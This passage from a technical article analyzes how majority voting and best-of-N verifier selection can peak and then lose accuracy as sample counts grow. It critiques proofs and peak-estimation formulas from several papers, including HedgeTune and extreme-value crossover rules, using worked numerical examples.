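Chen and colleagues describe the same four shapes, but their theorem has the condition on the share of easy problems backwards. Under the printed condition, accuracy in the example would rise with every extra vote, but it starts at 64% and ends at 60%. The error comes from a false step in the proof, that p1(1 − p1) is greater than p2(1 − p2) whenever p1 + p2 is greater than 1. In the example, the two products are 0.16 and 0.24. The paper's simulations agree with the table above. With solve rates of 0.85 and 0.1, accuracy rises throughout when 60% of the problems are easy, and dips before rising when 40% are.

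The closed form for the peak is unaffected. Chen and colleagues list optimal counts for 15 combinations of solve rates and group shares. Computing 2R from the stated parameters and rounding to the nearest whole number, with a minimum of one, reproduces all 15. For example, with 60% easy problems and p2 = 0.4, 2R is 10.7 at p1 = 0.75 and 30.3 at p1 = 0.65, and the paper lists 11 and 30.

Some of the listed optima are even numbers. If the system breaks ties at random, an even number of votes is as accurate as the odd number just below it, because the extra vote is as likely to create a tie by erasing a one-vote lead as by erasing a one-vote deficit. Thirty votes are therefore no better than 29, and the exact optimum in that setting is 31, though the difference in accuracy is negligible.

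The paper reports that the predicted count matched the observed optimum in all 15 simulations, each with parameters estimated from 100 simulated problems. The simulated problems had exactly two levels of difficulty, as the theory assumes. The result supports the algebra and the estimation method, but it doesn't test the prediction on the range of solve rates found in real benchmarks.

Even when the problems really do fall into two groups, the peak can be hard to locate if the groups' solve rates are about equally far from 1/2. In the setting that peaks at 31 votes, lowering p1 from 0.65 to 0.62 moves the peak to 63. Staying at 31 votes would lower accuracy by only about 0.6 points, because the curve is nearly flat over that range.

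### Filtering before the vote

Chen and colleagues also study a variant called Filter-Vote. The language model generates several answers, then reviews each one and judges it correct or wrong. The system takes a majority vote among the answers judged correct, or among all the answers if none are.

The share of accepted answers that are right is the accuracy ceiling, L = pt/s, so on a two-answer task the vote behaves as if the solve rate were L instead of p. With enough samples, the majority is right if L is above 1/2, which requires

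f/t < p/(1 − p)

On the hard problems of the voting example, p is 0.4 and the filter must have f/t below 0.67. A filter with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 easily meets this condition and raises L to 0.86. Accuracy on both groups then improves with every extra vote, and the peak disappears.

A weaker filter, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.7, gives an L of 0.46 on the hard problems, so their accuracy still falls to zero in the limit, only more slowly. On the easy problems, L rises from 0.80 to 0.84. With these values, the voting formula moves the peak from seven votes to nine accepted answers, or roughly eleven samples, and raises peak accuracy from 69.6% to about 76%. The limit is still 60%, so a mediocre filter can improve accuracy at moderate sample counts without preventing the eventual decline.

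A filter can also make an easy problem hard. If p = 0.6 but the reviewer accepts 30% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, L is 0.43. With more samples, accuracy on this problem would rise to 100% under plain voting but falls towards zero under filtered voting. This is a particular risk when a model reviews its own answers, because the misunderstanding that produced a wrong answer may also lead the model to approve it.

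Chen and colleagues tested Vote and Filter-Vote with GPT-3.5 on AVERITEC, a set of 500 claims that the model must classify as supported, refuted, subject to conflicting evidence, or lacking enough evidence. As the number of calls increased from 2 to 1,000, accuracy rose and then fell for both methods. When a task has more than two possible answers, a problem is hard if some wrong answer is more common than the right one, even if neither has a majority. On one claim, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer 34% of the time and a particular wrong answer 56% of the time, so plain voting converges on the wrong answer. A filter could reverse this only if its acceptance rate for that wrong answer were less than 61% of its rate for the right one.

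The GPT-3.5 curves come from 400 stored answers per question. For each vote count, the researchers drew answers from this pool at random, with replacement, and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions. This sampling makes the draws independent, and the limit of each curve depends on the most common answer in the pool. The curves are a fair test of how voting behaves under the theory's assumption of independence, but they do not test the assumption itself.

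### Fitting a curve to each problem

Real problems do not fall neatly into two groups, so Chen and colleagues also propose a model that fits a separate curve to each problem and averages the results. For an easy problem, accuracy after N votes takes the form

1 − exp(−(a·N + b·√N + c))

and for a hard problem it is exp(−(a·N + b·√N + c)). The constants a, b and c differ between problems. To choose between the two forms, the method compares the majority answer in a small labelled sample with the correct answer. It then fits the constants to the accuracy observed at a few small vote counts.

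On simulated benchmarks with two levels of difficulty, the researchers fitted the model to accuracy at one to five calls and predicted accuracy at up to 100. The mean squared error was between 10^−6 and 10^−4, or a typical error of 0.1 to 1 percentage point. On AVERITEC, they fitted the model to accuracy at six call counts from 2 to 100 and found a high correlation between predicted and measured accuracy.

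Choosing between the two forms is the method's weak point when there are few labelled samples. A problem with p = 0.4 has a 32% chance of getting a majority of right answers in five samples, and the method would then treat it as easy and predict that its accuracy rises to 100%. In the benchmark with 60% of problems at 0.8 and 40% at 0.4, classifying every problem from five samples gives an expected limit of 69.2%, which is the accuracy of a five-vote majority. The true limit is 60%, so the predicted curve would miss most of the decline. The simulations avoided this error because their inputs were accuracies averaged over 1,000 runs, which contain far more information than five answers per problem.

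## Computing the peak from the verifier's scores

Top-score selection can become less accurate as the sample count grows, even on a single problem. To predict when this happens, the calculation uses local precision across the whole range of scores, because the true-positive and false-positive rates are not enough.

### Accuracy as an average of local precision

Replace each answer's score with its percentile u, the share of the model's answers to the same problem that score lower. If no two answers tie, a random answer is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. All N answers land below u with probability u^N, so the percentile of the highest-scoring answer has density N·u^(N−1). Write η(u) for the local precision at percentile u. A winning answer at that percentile is right with probability η(u), and averaging over all the places where the winner can land gives

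P(N) = ∫ η(u) · N u^(N−1) du

with the integral running from 0 to 1. At N = 1 every percentile has the same weight and P(1) is the solve rate p. As N grows, the weight moves towards u = 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so rescaling them without changing the order leaves the curve as it is.

Iyengar proves the same result in the form P(N) = N·p·E[H(Y)^(N−1)]. Here Y is the score of a random right answer, H(Y) is the share of all answers that score below it, and E is the average over right answers. The factor N appears because any of the N answers can win. Each is right with probability p, and if a right answer scores Y, the other N − 1 all score lower with probability H(Y)^(N−1). Substituting the percentile u for H(Y) gives the integral, because right answers between u and u + du make up a share η(u) du of all answers.

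### Scores in bands

Many verifiers produce ties. A judge that grades from 0 to 10, for example, gives thousands of answers only eleven different scores. Iyengar's second formula covers this case. Number the score bands from the bottom, let η_b be the local precision in band b, and let u_b be the share of answers in band b or lower, with u_0 = 0. The winner comes from band b if all N answers lie in band b or lower, but not all of them lie below it. Therefore

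P(N) = Σ η_b · (u_b^N − u_(b−1)^N)

The formula assumes the system breaks ties at random. Taking the earliest of the tied answers gives the same accuracy, because the order of independent samples carries no information. A rule that prefers the shortest answer could change the accuracy.

Take an invented problem on which local precision is 0.1 in the lower half of the scores, 0.6 in the next 49% and 0.2 in the top 1%. The solve rate is 0.05 + 0.294 + 0.002 = 0.346. Putting the band edges 0.5 and 0.99 into the formula and collecting terms gives

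P(N) = 0.2 + 0.4·0.99^N − 0.5·0.5^N

| Sample count | Winner from lower half | Winner from next 49% | Winner from top 1% | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 34.6% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 84.5% | 3.0% | 52.6% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 92.4% | 6.8% | 56.9% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 81.8% | 18.2% | 52.7% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 36.6% | 63.4% | 34.6% |
| Limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20% |

Accuracy peaks at seven samples. At 100 samples, it is no higher than with a single sample.

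The choice of bands matters most at the top. Splitting these scores only at the median would merge the two upper bands into one that is 59.2% correct. The formula would then predict that accuracy climbs to 59.2% and stays there, which would be off by two points at seven samples and by 25 points at 100. Predicting accuracy at N samples requires bands fine enough to separate roughly the top 1/N of the scores from the rest.

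### Finding the turning point

An extra sample matters only if it lifts the winner into a higher band. The winner crosses the edge u_b when the first N answers all lie at or below the edge and the new one lies above it, which has probability u_b^N · (1 − u_b). Accuracy then changes by the difference in local precision across that edge. Adding up the edges gives

P(N + 1) − P(N) = Σ (η_(b+1) − η_b) · (1 − u_b) · u_b^N

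If local precision rises at every edge, every term is positive and accuracy cannot fall. The terms also shrink as N grows, so each sample then adds less accuracy than the one before. Therefore, if the gains grow from one sample to the next, local precision must fall somewhere, even if accuracy has not yet started to drop.

In the example, the change is 0.25·0.5^N − 0.004·0.99^N. This has the same form as the gains and losses from easy and hard problems, so the same balance formula applies. The turning point is ln(0.25/0.004) / ln(0.99/0.5) = 6.05, which we round up to get the peak at N = 7. For the three-band problem at the start, whose band edges are 0.82 and 0.98, the formula gives 13.3, so the peak is at N = 14.

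The width and precision of the top band have little effect on where the peak falls. Doubling the band's local precision to 0.4 moves the peak from seven samples to eight, although the ceiling doubles to 40%. Shrinking the band from 1% of answers to 0.1%, and widening the middle band to match, moves the peak to ten samples, but accuracy then declines much more slowly and is still 56.2% at 100 samples.

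For scores without bands, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, treat N as a continuous number and set the derivative of P(N) to zero:

∫ η(u) · (1 + N ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

They call the solution the hacking threshold, since "reward hacking" is the usual name for raising a proxy score while lowering the quality it should measure. The factor 1 + N ln u is negative below the percentile e^(−1/N) and positive above it. A small increase in N therefore moves weight from answers below that percentile to answers above it. At the peak, the answers that gain weight are on average as accurate as those that lose it. The dividing percentile is the 87th at seven samples and the 99th at 100.

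Solving the condition for the banded example gives N = 6.52, which rounds to 7. Rounding can miss the exact peak by one when two neighboring counts give almost the same accuracy, but the loss is then negligible.

Khalaf and colleagues include a case that can be solved by hand. The true reward at percentile u is proportional to u^12·(1 − u), scaled so that its highest value is 1. If we treat this reward as the local precision, it is close to zero for most answers, reaches its maximum at the 92nd percentile and returns to zero at the very top. The integral is then proportional to N / ((N + 12)(N + 13)), which peaks at N = √156 ≈ 12.5. Accuracy is 67.9% with either 12 or 13 samples, compared with 18.7% with one sample and 31.8% with 80. The highest-scoring of 12 answers has an average percentile of 12/13, which is where local precision is highest.

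### How many times the curve can turn

Khalaf and colleagues state in their main theorem that the curve either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. They assume that the true reward is bounded and non-negative, and that the selection rule meets two conditions on how it shifts weight as its parameter, here N, grows. Increasing N must favor higher scores over lower ones throughout the range, and the rate at which the log density changes with N, which is 1/N + ln u, must increase with u. Top-score selection meets both conditions for any verifier. If the theorem were correct, no pattern of local precision could make accuracy change direction twice.

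Adding a fourth band to the earlier example gives a counterexample. This band contains the top 0.01% of answers and has a local precision of 0.9, perhaps because only complete and carefully checked solutions score that high.

| Sample count | Three bands | Four bands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| 7 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| 100 | 34.6% | 35.3% |
| 407 | 20.7% | 23.5% |
| 10,000 | 20.0% | 64.2% |
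| Limit | 20% | 90% |

With four bands, accuracy peaks at seven samples, falls until 407 samples, and then rises again. It exceeds the earlier peak from about 7,500 samples on. Local precision here is bounded and non-negative, as the theorem requires.

The proof relies on a result by Samuel Karlin, which limits how often a weighted average of a fixed function can change sign as the weights shift. Khalaf and colleagues apply it to the product of the reward and (1/N + ln u), which changes with N and so is not fixed.

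A weaker rule does hold, which is that accuracy changes direction at most as many times as local precision does. The change in accuracy from one more sample is a weighted sum of powers u_b^N, and the sign of each coefficient shows whether local precision rises or falls at that edge. By the exponential version of Descartes' rule of signs, such a sum changes sign no more often than its coefficients do. If local precision rises and then falls, accuracy has at most one turning point, which is a peak. In the four-band case, both change direction twice.

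Khalaf and colleagues also give a test for which shape to expect, based on the slope of the true reward at the lowest and highest scores. They predict a rise followed by a fall when the reward is increasing at the bottom of the range and decreasing at the top. Accuracy must eventually fall if local precision is falling at the very top, but rising precision at the bottom does not guarantee that accuracy rises first. For example, if local precision is η(u) = 0.5 + 0.4u − 0.8u², it rises from 50% at the bottom to 55% at the 25th percentile and then falls to 10% at the top. The test predicts a peak, but accuracy drops from 43.3% with one sample to 36.7% with two and keeps falling.

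A better test of whether accuracy rises at first is the gain from a second sample. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives an expression for this gain that simplifies to p(1 − p)(2A − 1), where A is the chance that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one, counting ties as half. Accuracy therefore rises at first exactly when A is above 1/2. In the three-band example, A is 0.767 and the second sample adds 12.1 percentage points. If A is above 1/2 and local precision falls at the highest scores, accuracy is certain to peak.

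### Solving for the peak with HedgeTune

HedgeTune, the procedure by Khalaf and colleagues, estimates the peak count from a set of answers with both verifier scores and true rewards. It has four steps:

1. Convert each verifier score to a percentile by ranking it among the collected scores.
2. For a trial value of N, replace the integral in the peak condition with a sum over the collected answers.
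3. Search for the N at which the sum is zero, using a standard root-finding method such as bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval containing the root.
4. Round the result to the nearest whole number.

The procedure needs the true reward for every answer in the set, but not the model's internal probabilities. Khalaf and colleagues describe collecting these rewards as a one-time calibration step. A stronger but slower judge could supply these labels, though the peak would then be for accuracy as measured by that judge.

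Root-finding may give the wrong count if the curve turns more than once. The four-band example has one root near seven samples and another near 407, where accuracy is the lowest in the whole range. For top-score selection, it is simpler to compute P(N) from the band formula at every whole number up to the largest count the budget allows, then choose the count with the highest value. This takes almost no computation, finds the best count however often the curve turns, and shows how much accuracy any other count would lose. With a small set of labels, estimating local precision near the top of the score range is the harder part, and the section on measuring the inputs covers it.

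Both methods extend to a benchmark if the engineer ranks scores separately within each problem. The formula for P(N) is linear in η, so averaging local precision across problems at each percentile and putting the average into the formula gives the benchmark's average accuracy exactly. Ranking all the scores together can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose a model always solves one problem and never solves another, and every answer to the first scores higher than every answer to the second. The pooled ranking places every right answer above every wrong one, so the formula would predict accuracy close to 100% with enough samples. The true accuracy is 50% at every sample count, because selection only compares answers to the same problem.

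HedgeTune also tunes two variants of top-score selection. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of samples whose average the user sets. Its accuracy is an average of P(N) over different sample counts, so it cannot exceed the accuracy at the best fixed count. In the three-band example it reaches at most 56.2%, compared with 56.9% for seven samples. Soft Best-of-N picks an answer at random from the pool, with a setting that controls how strongly it favors higher scores. In the same example, when applied to percentiles and an unlimited pool, it can hold accuracy at 56%, while ordinary top-score selection falls to 20%. Khalaf and colleagues warn that their single-turning-point theorem does not cover Soft Best-of-N and that standard estimates of its distribution can be numerically unstable.

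### The ceiling and the ROC curve

With unlimited samples, the selected answer comes from the top of the score range, so the accuracy ceiling is the local precision there. For banded scores, this is the share of correct answers in the highest band the model reaches. For continuous scores, it is the limit of η(u) as u approaches 1, if it exists. Answers that make up a tiny fraction of the model's output can therefore determine the ceiling.

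Dorner and colleagues describe the same limit with the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If the verifier accepts every answer whose score reaches some threshold, each threshold gives a false-positive rate f and a true-positive rate t. The ROC curve plots t against f as the threshold falls, running from (0, 0), where the verifier accepts nothing, to (1, 1), where it accepts everything.

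The slope of the curve at a given score, m, shows how much more common that score is among right answers than among wrong ones. Bayes' rule converts the slope into local precision:

η = p·m / (p·m + 1 − p)

Dorner and colleagues prove that this expression, with the slope at the origin in place of m, is the ceiling for top-score selection. In the three-band example, the top band contains 0.58% of the right answers and 1.22% of the wrong ones, so the slope at the origin is 0.47 and the ceiling is 20%. Whenever this slope is below 1, the ceiling is below the solve rate.

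The slope formula holds except when some right answers score higher than every wrong answer. In that case, the curve starts above the origin and the ceiling is 100%.

The ceiling for accept/reject selection has the same form, with t/f in place of m. On the plot, t/f is the slope of the line from the origin to the chosen threshold's point on the curve. As the threshold rises, this slope approaches the slope of the curve at the origin. A very strict threshold therefore gives the same ceiling as top-score selection with a very large pool, which is good or bad depending on the verifier.

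In the three-band example, accepting any answer that scores above the median works better than choosing the highest-scoring answer. A system that draws until an answer passes this threshold needs two draws on average and is right 59.2% of the time. Choosing the higher-scoring of two samples gives 46.7% accuracy, and top-score selection peaks at 56.9%. Raising the threshold to the 99th percentile increases the average to 100 draws and lowers accuracy to 20%, compared with 34.6% for choosing the highest-scoring of 100 samples.

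Dorner and colleagues prove that thresholding is at least as accurate as top-score selection for the same average number of draws if the ROC curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases from left to right. The comparison at 100 draws shows why they need this condition. The example's curve is not concave, because its slope rises from 0.47 to 2.84 before falling to 0.21.

Concavity also rules out a peak. Moving right along the ROC curve means moving down through the scores, so a slope that never increases means that local precision never falls as the score rises. Dorner and colleagues reach this conclusion from a formula that counts wrong winners instead of right ones,

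P(N) = 1 − (1 − p) · N · ∫ (1 − s)^(N−1) df

where s is the acceptance rate at the threshold with false-positive rate f. A wrong answer at that threshold wins if the other N − 1 answers all score lower, and 1 − s is the chance that each of them does. This is Iyengar's formula seen from the other side. For an engineer with a plotted ROC curve, a stretch that gets steeper towards the right is the visible warning that accuracy might fall.

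### Why a short curve does not reveal the ceiling

Accuracy at small sample counts is little help in predicting accuracy in the limit. Dorner and colleagues prove that for any verifier whose ceiling is below 100%, any sample count n, and any tolerance, however small, there are two other verifiers whose accuracy stays within that tolerance of the first's at every count up to n. In the limit, the accuracy of one falls to zero and that of the other approaches 100%.

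In the band formula, changing local precision only in the top share d of the scores changes P(N) by at most N·d, because the change matters only when at least one of the N answers lands there. With d = 0.0001, accuracy at 100 samples changes by no more than one percentage point, but the ceiling can move to any value. The three-band and four-band examples have ceilings of 20% and 90%, but their accuracies at 100 samples differ by only 0.7 points, a gap that would take tens of thousands of separate 100-sample trials to detect reliably.

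Assuming a concave ROC curve rules out a collapse, because accuracy then cannot fall below a level it has already reached. But the assumption does not provide a useful upper limit. Dorner and colleagues show that a measured accuracy curve produced by a concave ROC curve is also compatible, within any tolerance, with another concave ROC curve whose ceiling is 100%. They show a similar result for thresholding, even when accuracy is known exactly at every level of average compute up to some budget. If the ROC curve is concave and accuracy is still rising at that budget, more compute could bring no improvement or lead to perfect accuracy.

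Their experiments show this divergence on a question from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The small model Qwen3-1.7B wrote the answers, and several language models scored them. Top-score accuracy was nearly the same for all the verifiers up to three samples but diverged with more samples. Predictions from the ROC curves closely matched each verifier's measured accuracy. The researchers used the same 1,000 answers to estimate the curves and to simulate selection, so the agreement supports the formula but does not show how well a small pilot would predict accuracy on fresh samples.

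A similar gap appeared over the whole GSM8K test set, where judges with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy at low sample counts but different accuracy at higher ones. Extrapolating from the early part of either curve would have missed the difference. To predict the later part, an engineer needs either labelled answers from the top of the score range or an assumption about the shape of the tails, such as that the scores are Gaussian.

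## Estimating the turning point from score tails

When a pilot contains few very high scores, an engineer can assume a mathematical shape for the upper tails, fit it to the scores of the available answers and extrapolate. Yano and colleagues do this by modeling top-score selection as a comparison between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one, where the submission is correct if the right answer scores higher.

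### How the highest score grows

A pool of N answers contains, on average, pN right answers and (1 − p)N wrong ones. Yano and colleagues treat these averages as the actual numbers, which makes little difference in a large pool. They then need to know how the highest of many scores behaves.

Extreme-value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood, describes such maxima. Its central theorem is a counterpart to the one that makes averages follow a bell curve. As the number of independent draws grows, the highest value, suitably shifted and rescaled, can settle into only three families of distribution:

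- The Gumbel family covers scores whose tails shrink about exponentially or faster, such as Gaussian scores.
- The Fréchet family covers heavy tails, which shrink only as a power of the score.
- The Weibull family covers many kinds of scores with a fixed maximum, such as those following a beta distribution.

For Gaussian scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ (called the spread here), the highest of m scores is roughly

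μ + σ·√(2 ln m)

The mean contributes a fixed amount, but the contribution of the spread keeps growing with m. A group of answers with a lower mean can therefore overtake the other group if its spread is larger. The growth is very slow, however. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the formula gives 2.15 for ten scores, 3.03 for a hundred and 4.29 for ten thousand. These values are also higher than the true medians of the highest score, which are 1.50, 2.46 and 3.81.

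### The four shapes for Gaussian scores

With Gaussian scores, the means determine whether accuracy rises or falls from one sample to two, because a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time exactly when right answers have the higher mean score. The spreads determine what accuracy approaches as the number of samples grows.

| | Right answers have the larger spread | Wrong answers have the larger spread |
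|---|---|---|
| Right answers have the higher mean | Rises towards 100% | Rises, then falls towards 0% |
| Wrong answers have the higher mean | Falls, then rises towards 100% | Falls towards 0% |

If the spreads are equal, the top-scoring sample almost always comes from the group with the higher mean once the sample count is large enough. If the means are also equal, the scores don't help distinguish correct samples from incorrect ones, and accuracy stays at the solve rate.

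These curves are the only ones possible for Gaussian scores, although Yano and colleagues describe them as typical behavior. The log ratio of the two score densities is quadratic in the score, so local precision, and therefore accuracy, changes direction at most once.

Even when accuracy rises towards 100%, it does so much more slowly than coverage. Suppose half the answers are right and the spread of their scores is r = 1.5 times that of the wrong answers. The chance that all N answers are wrong halves with every sample, but the error rate of top-score selection shrinks only as a power of N. Yano and colleagues first use an extreme-value approximation to derive an exponent of 2(r − 1), ignoring slowly varying factors. A direct calculation with the Gaussian distribution, in an appendix, gives r² − 1. For r = 1.5 these are 1 and 1.25, so the approximation correctly predicts a power law but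 underestimates how fast the error shrinks.

### The crossover formula

Accuracy rises and then falls when right answers have the higher mean and wrong answers have the larger spread. To estimate when the wrong answers catch up, Yano and colleagues set the two approximate maxima equal. With subscripts c for correct and w for wrong,

μ_c + σ_c·√(2 ln N) = μ_w + σ_w·√(2 ln N)

The equation uses N on both sides, although the groups contain pN and (1 − p)N answers, because a constant factor inside the logarithm matters little when N is very large. Solving for N gives the crossover count:

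N = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

The mean gap is in the numerator and the spread gap is in the denominator, so the crossover comes later when the lead in the mean is larger and earlier when the difference in spread is larger.

Yano and colleagues present this count only as a rough scale, but in the caption to their plot of simulated Gaussian scores they describe it as matching the observed optimum. They also use the formula as a stopping rule, with means and spreads fitted to unlabelled scores. The rule never stops before 32 samples because the extreme-value approximation is unreliable for small pools. Even at 32 samples, the approximation is off by 3% to 4% on average.

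### Testing the formula against the exact peak

When the score distributions are known, the formula for top-score selection gives the exact accuracy at every sample count. Two invented examples both have p = 0.5, a spread of 1 for right answers and a spread of 1.5 for wrong answers. The mean gap is 1 in the first and 2 in the second, so the crossover formula gives e² ≈ 7.4 samples for the first and e⁸ ≈ 2,981 for the second.

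| Sample count | Accuracy, mean gap 1 | Accuracy, mean gap 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| 4 | 64.5% | 80.3% |
| 5 | 64.7% | 82.5% |
| 25 | 57.8% | 87.0% |
| 256 | 35% | 83% |
| 3,000 | 12% | 72% |

With a mean gap of 1, accuracy peaks at five samples, and using seven instead lowers it by only 0.4 percentage points. With a gap of 2, it peaks near 25. Using the formula's estimate of 2,981 would require about 120 times as many samples and lower accuracy by 15 percentage points.

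The crossover is supposed to mark the sample count at which the best right answer and the best wrong answer are equally likely to score higher. Accuracy there is about 50%, so if accuracy climbs well above 50% before it falls, that sample count must come after the peak.

Accuracy rises at first mainly because larger pools are more likely to contain a right answer. When one right answer is compared with one wrong answer, the right one scores higher 71% of the time with a gap of 1 and 87% of the time with a gap of 2. Peak accuracy is no higher than this in the first example and about the same in the second. Once nearly every pool contains several right answers, increasing the pool size no longer helps in this way, and the larger spread of the wrong answers' scores starts to lower accuracy. At that point, the best right answer still typically scores well above the best wrong one. With a gap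 of 2 and 25 samples, their typical scores are 3.6 and 2.4 points above the mean of the wrong answers.

The formula also gives an inaccurate estimate of when right and wrong answers become equally likely to win. At 2,981 samples, it predicts that both top scores will be 6 points above the wrong mean, but their actual medians are about 5.3 for right answers and 5.0 for wrong ones, so right answers still win 72% of the time. Accuracy falls to 50% only at roughly 45,000 samples. With a gap of 1, it reaches 50% at about 60 samples, far beyond the predicted 7.4. The formula's estimate is near the peak in that example because the crossover comes much later than the peak and the formula underestimates it by nearly the same amount.

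Yano and colleagues also give a version that accounts for the solve rate by using pN and (1 − p)N inside the logarithms. They leave it out of their stopping rule because it made very little difference to accuracy. In the two examples, the adjusted version doubles the predictions to 14.8 and 5,962, which are closer to the even race but further from the peak.

On a harder problem, the corrected equation may have no solution. It has none when p = 0.1 and the mean gap is 2, because the best wrong answer typically outscores the best correct one at every sample count. Accuracy still peaks, at about 43% near 60 samples. The simple formula ignores p, so it gives 2,981 samples again.

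### A better rule of thumb

Selection accuracy should peak roughly at the pool size where the winning answer typically has the score with the highest local precision. A smaller pool usually produces a winner below that score, and a larger pool usually produces one above it. If a share q of all answers scores above that point, a pool of 1/q answers contains one of them on average, so 1/q is a rough estimate of the sample count at the peak.

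For Gaussian scores where wrong answers have the larger spread, setting the slope of local precision to zero gives the best score:

y* = μ_w + (μ_c − μ_w)·σ_w² / (σ_w² − σ_c²)

The solve rate does not appear here, because it changes how high local precision gets but not the score at which it is highest. It does affect the share above that score, which is

q = p·Q((y* − μ_c)/σ_c) + (1 − p)·Q((y* − μ_w)/σ_w)

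where Q(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds z.

With a mean gap of 1, the best score is 1.8 points above the mean of the wrong answers. About 21.2% of right answers and 11.5% of wrong ones score higher, an average of 16.4%, so the rule puts the peak at 1/0.164, or about 6.1 samples. With a gap of 2, the best score is 3.6 points above the wrong answers' mean, the average share above it is 3.15%, and the rule gives 32 samples. The exact peaks are at 5 and about 25 samples, so the rule slightly overestimates both, but using its estimates lowers accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. For the problem with p = 0.1, the rule gives 78 samples instead of 60, again lowering accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

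The best score also explains why the crossover formula gets worse as the mean gap grows. With a gap of 2, the best score is 1.6 spreads above the mean of the right answers, while the even race requires a right answer 4 spreads above that mean. About one right answer in 18 scores more than 1.6 spreads above the mean, but only one in 32,000 scores more than 4 above it.

Accuracy is an average of local precision, so it cannot exceed the highest local precision. This limit is 69% for a gap of 1 and 88% for a gap of 2, compared with actual peaks of 64.7% and 87.0%.

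The rule doesn't require Gaussian scores. In the case Khalaf and colleagues solve by hand, local precision is highest at the 12/13 quantile, so the rule gives 13 samples, and the exact optimum is 12.5. The rule works less well when local precision is flat over a wide range. In the earlier example where local precision is 60% from the median to the 99th percentile, the share above the best score could be anything from 50% to 1%, so the rule gives any count from 2 to 100, while the true peak is at 7.

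An engineer who has fitted score distributions can avoid this problem by calculating the whole curve. The rule is mainly useful for checking that calculation and for judging how much data it needs. For example, if the rule puts the peak at 500 samples, that peak depends on the top 0.2% of scores, and a pilot of 64 answers will usually contain none of them.

### Sensitivity to the spread gap

The crossover formula divides by the square of the spread gap and exponentiates the result, so a 10% error in the spread gap changes the exponent by about 20%. With a mean gap of 2, reducing the spread gap from 0.50 to 0.45 raises the predicted count from 2,981 to about 19,500, and increasing it to 0.55 lowers the prediction to about 740. Misestimating the spread of the wrong answers by just over 3% could cause an error of this size.

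The tail-share rule is much less sensitive. The next table varies only the spread of the wrong answers, with p = 0.5, a mean gap of 2 and a spread of 1 for the right answers.

| Wrong spread | Crossover formula | Tail-share rule | Exact peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 268,000 | 98 | about 70 |
| 1.5 | 2,981 | 32 | about 25 |
| 1.6 | 259 | 17 | about 13 |

Over this range, the crossover count changes by a factor of about 1,000, the tail-share count by a factor of 6 and the true peak by a factor of 5. Accuracy is also nearly flat around the peak. If the true spread is 1.5 but an engineer estimates 1.45, the rule gives 51 samples instead of 32, and accuracy is still within half a point of the maximum.

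Small pilots produce much larger errors than this. With 32 right and 32 wrong answers, the standard error of the estimated spread gap in this example is about 0.23, nearly half the gap. An estimate one standard error too low gives a crossover count in the hundreds of billions, while an estimate one standard error too high gives about 45.

The same instability appears with published reward-model statistics. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to MATH problems, scored by the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model based on Qwen3, Yano and colleagues report mean scores of 8.3 for right answers and 4.7 for wrong ones, with variances of 7.1 and 12. Applying the formula to the corresponding standard deviations gives a crossover of about 25,000. But the paper rounds the variances to two digits, and values consistent with that rounding give crossovers from about 4,300 to 296,000. These statistics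 describe the whole dataset, so even a precise value would not give the crossover for any one problem.

### Power-law tails

Other tail shapes change both how fast accuracy declines and the limit it approaches. Iyengar's result still applies, so the limit is the local precision at the top of the score range. That precision depends on how the density of right answers compares with the density of wrong answers as the score rises.

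| Type of tail | Accuracy approaches 100% if | Accuracy approaches 0% if | The limit lies in between if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Right answers have the larger spread, or equal spreads and the higher mean | Wrong answers have the larger spread, or equal spreads and the higher mean | The two distributions are identical |
| Power law | The right tail has the smaller exponent | The wrong tail has the smaller exponent | The exponents are equal |
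| Shared maximum, with power-law behavior near it | Right answers have the smaller exponent near the maximum | Wrong answers have the smaller exponent near the maximum | The exponents are equal |

With a power-law tail, the probability that a score exceeds a large value y falls in proportion to y^(−ρ), where a smaller ρ means a heavier tail. The highest of m scores grows in proportion to m^(1/ρ), much faster than for Gaussian scores, so any fixed lead in the mean soon becomes irrelevant. If ρ = 3, for example, a pool a thousand times larger has a typical top score about ten times higher.

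An invented example shows how much earlier this makes the crossover. Suppose both groups have power-law tails with ρ = 3, the wrong answers' tail is stretched by a factor of 1.5, and right answers receive a fixed bonus of 2 points. The best of m right answers then scores about 2 + m^(1/3), and the best of m wrong answers about 1.5·m^(1/3). These are equal at m = 64, or 128 samples in total if half are right. With a mean gap of 2 and the same spreads, the Gaussian formula gives 2,981.

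Far out in the tail of this example, the fixed bonus no longer matters and wrong answers are 1.5³ = 3.4 times as common as right ones, so accuracy levels off at 1/(1 + 3.4) = 23%. The Gaussian model predicts that accuracy falls to zero whenever wrong answers have even a slightly larger spread than right ones. With other tails, accuracy may level off well above zero, so observing a decline is not enough to predict how far it will fall.

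### Scores with a maximum

Many verifiers produce scores between 0 and 1, so a Gaussian fit is risky in the upper tail. *UniScale* (2026), a study of how to choose models and sampling methods together, reports statistics for 105,840 verifier scores. Right answers had a mean of 0.882 and a spread of 0.183, with most scores close to 1, while wrong answers had a mean of 0.596 and a spread of 0.293. Under the Gaussian conditions, accuracy should rise and then fall, with a crossover at 28 samples.

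This prediction requires scores that cannot occur. At 28 samples, the formula puts both top scores at about 1.36, but the maximum is 1. In the fitted Gaussian model, local precision peaks at a score of 1.06, which is also impossible. It is still rising at 1, so the model shows no sign of a peak within the range of possible scores.

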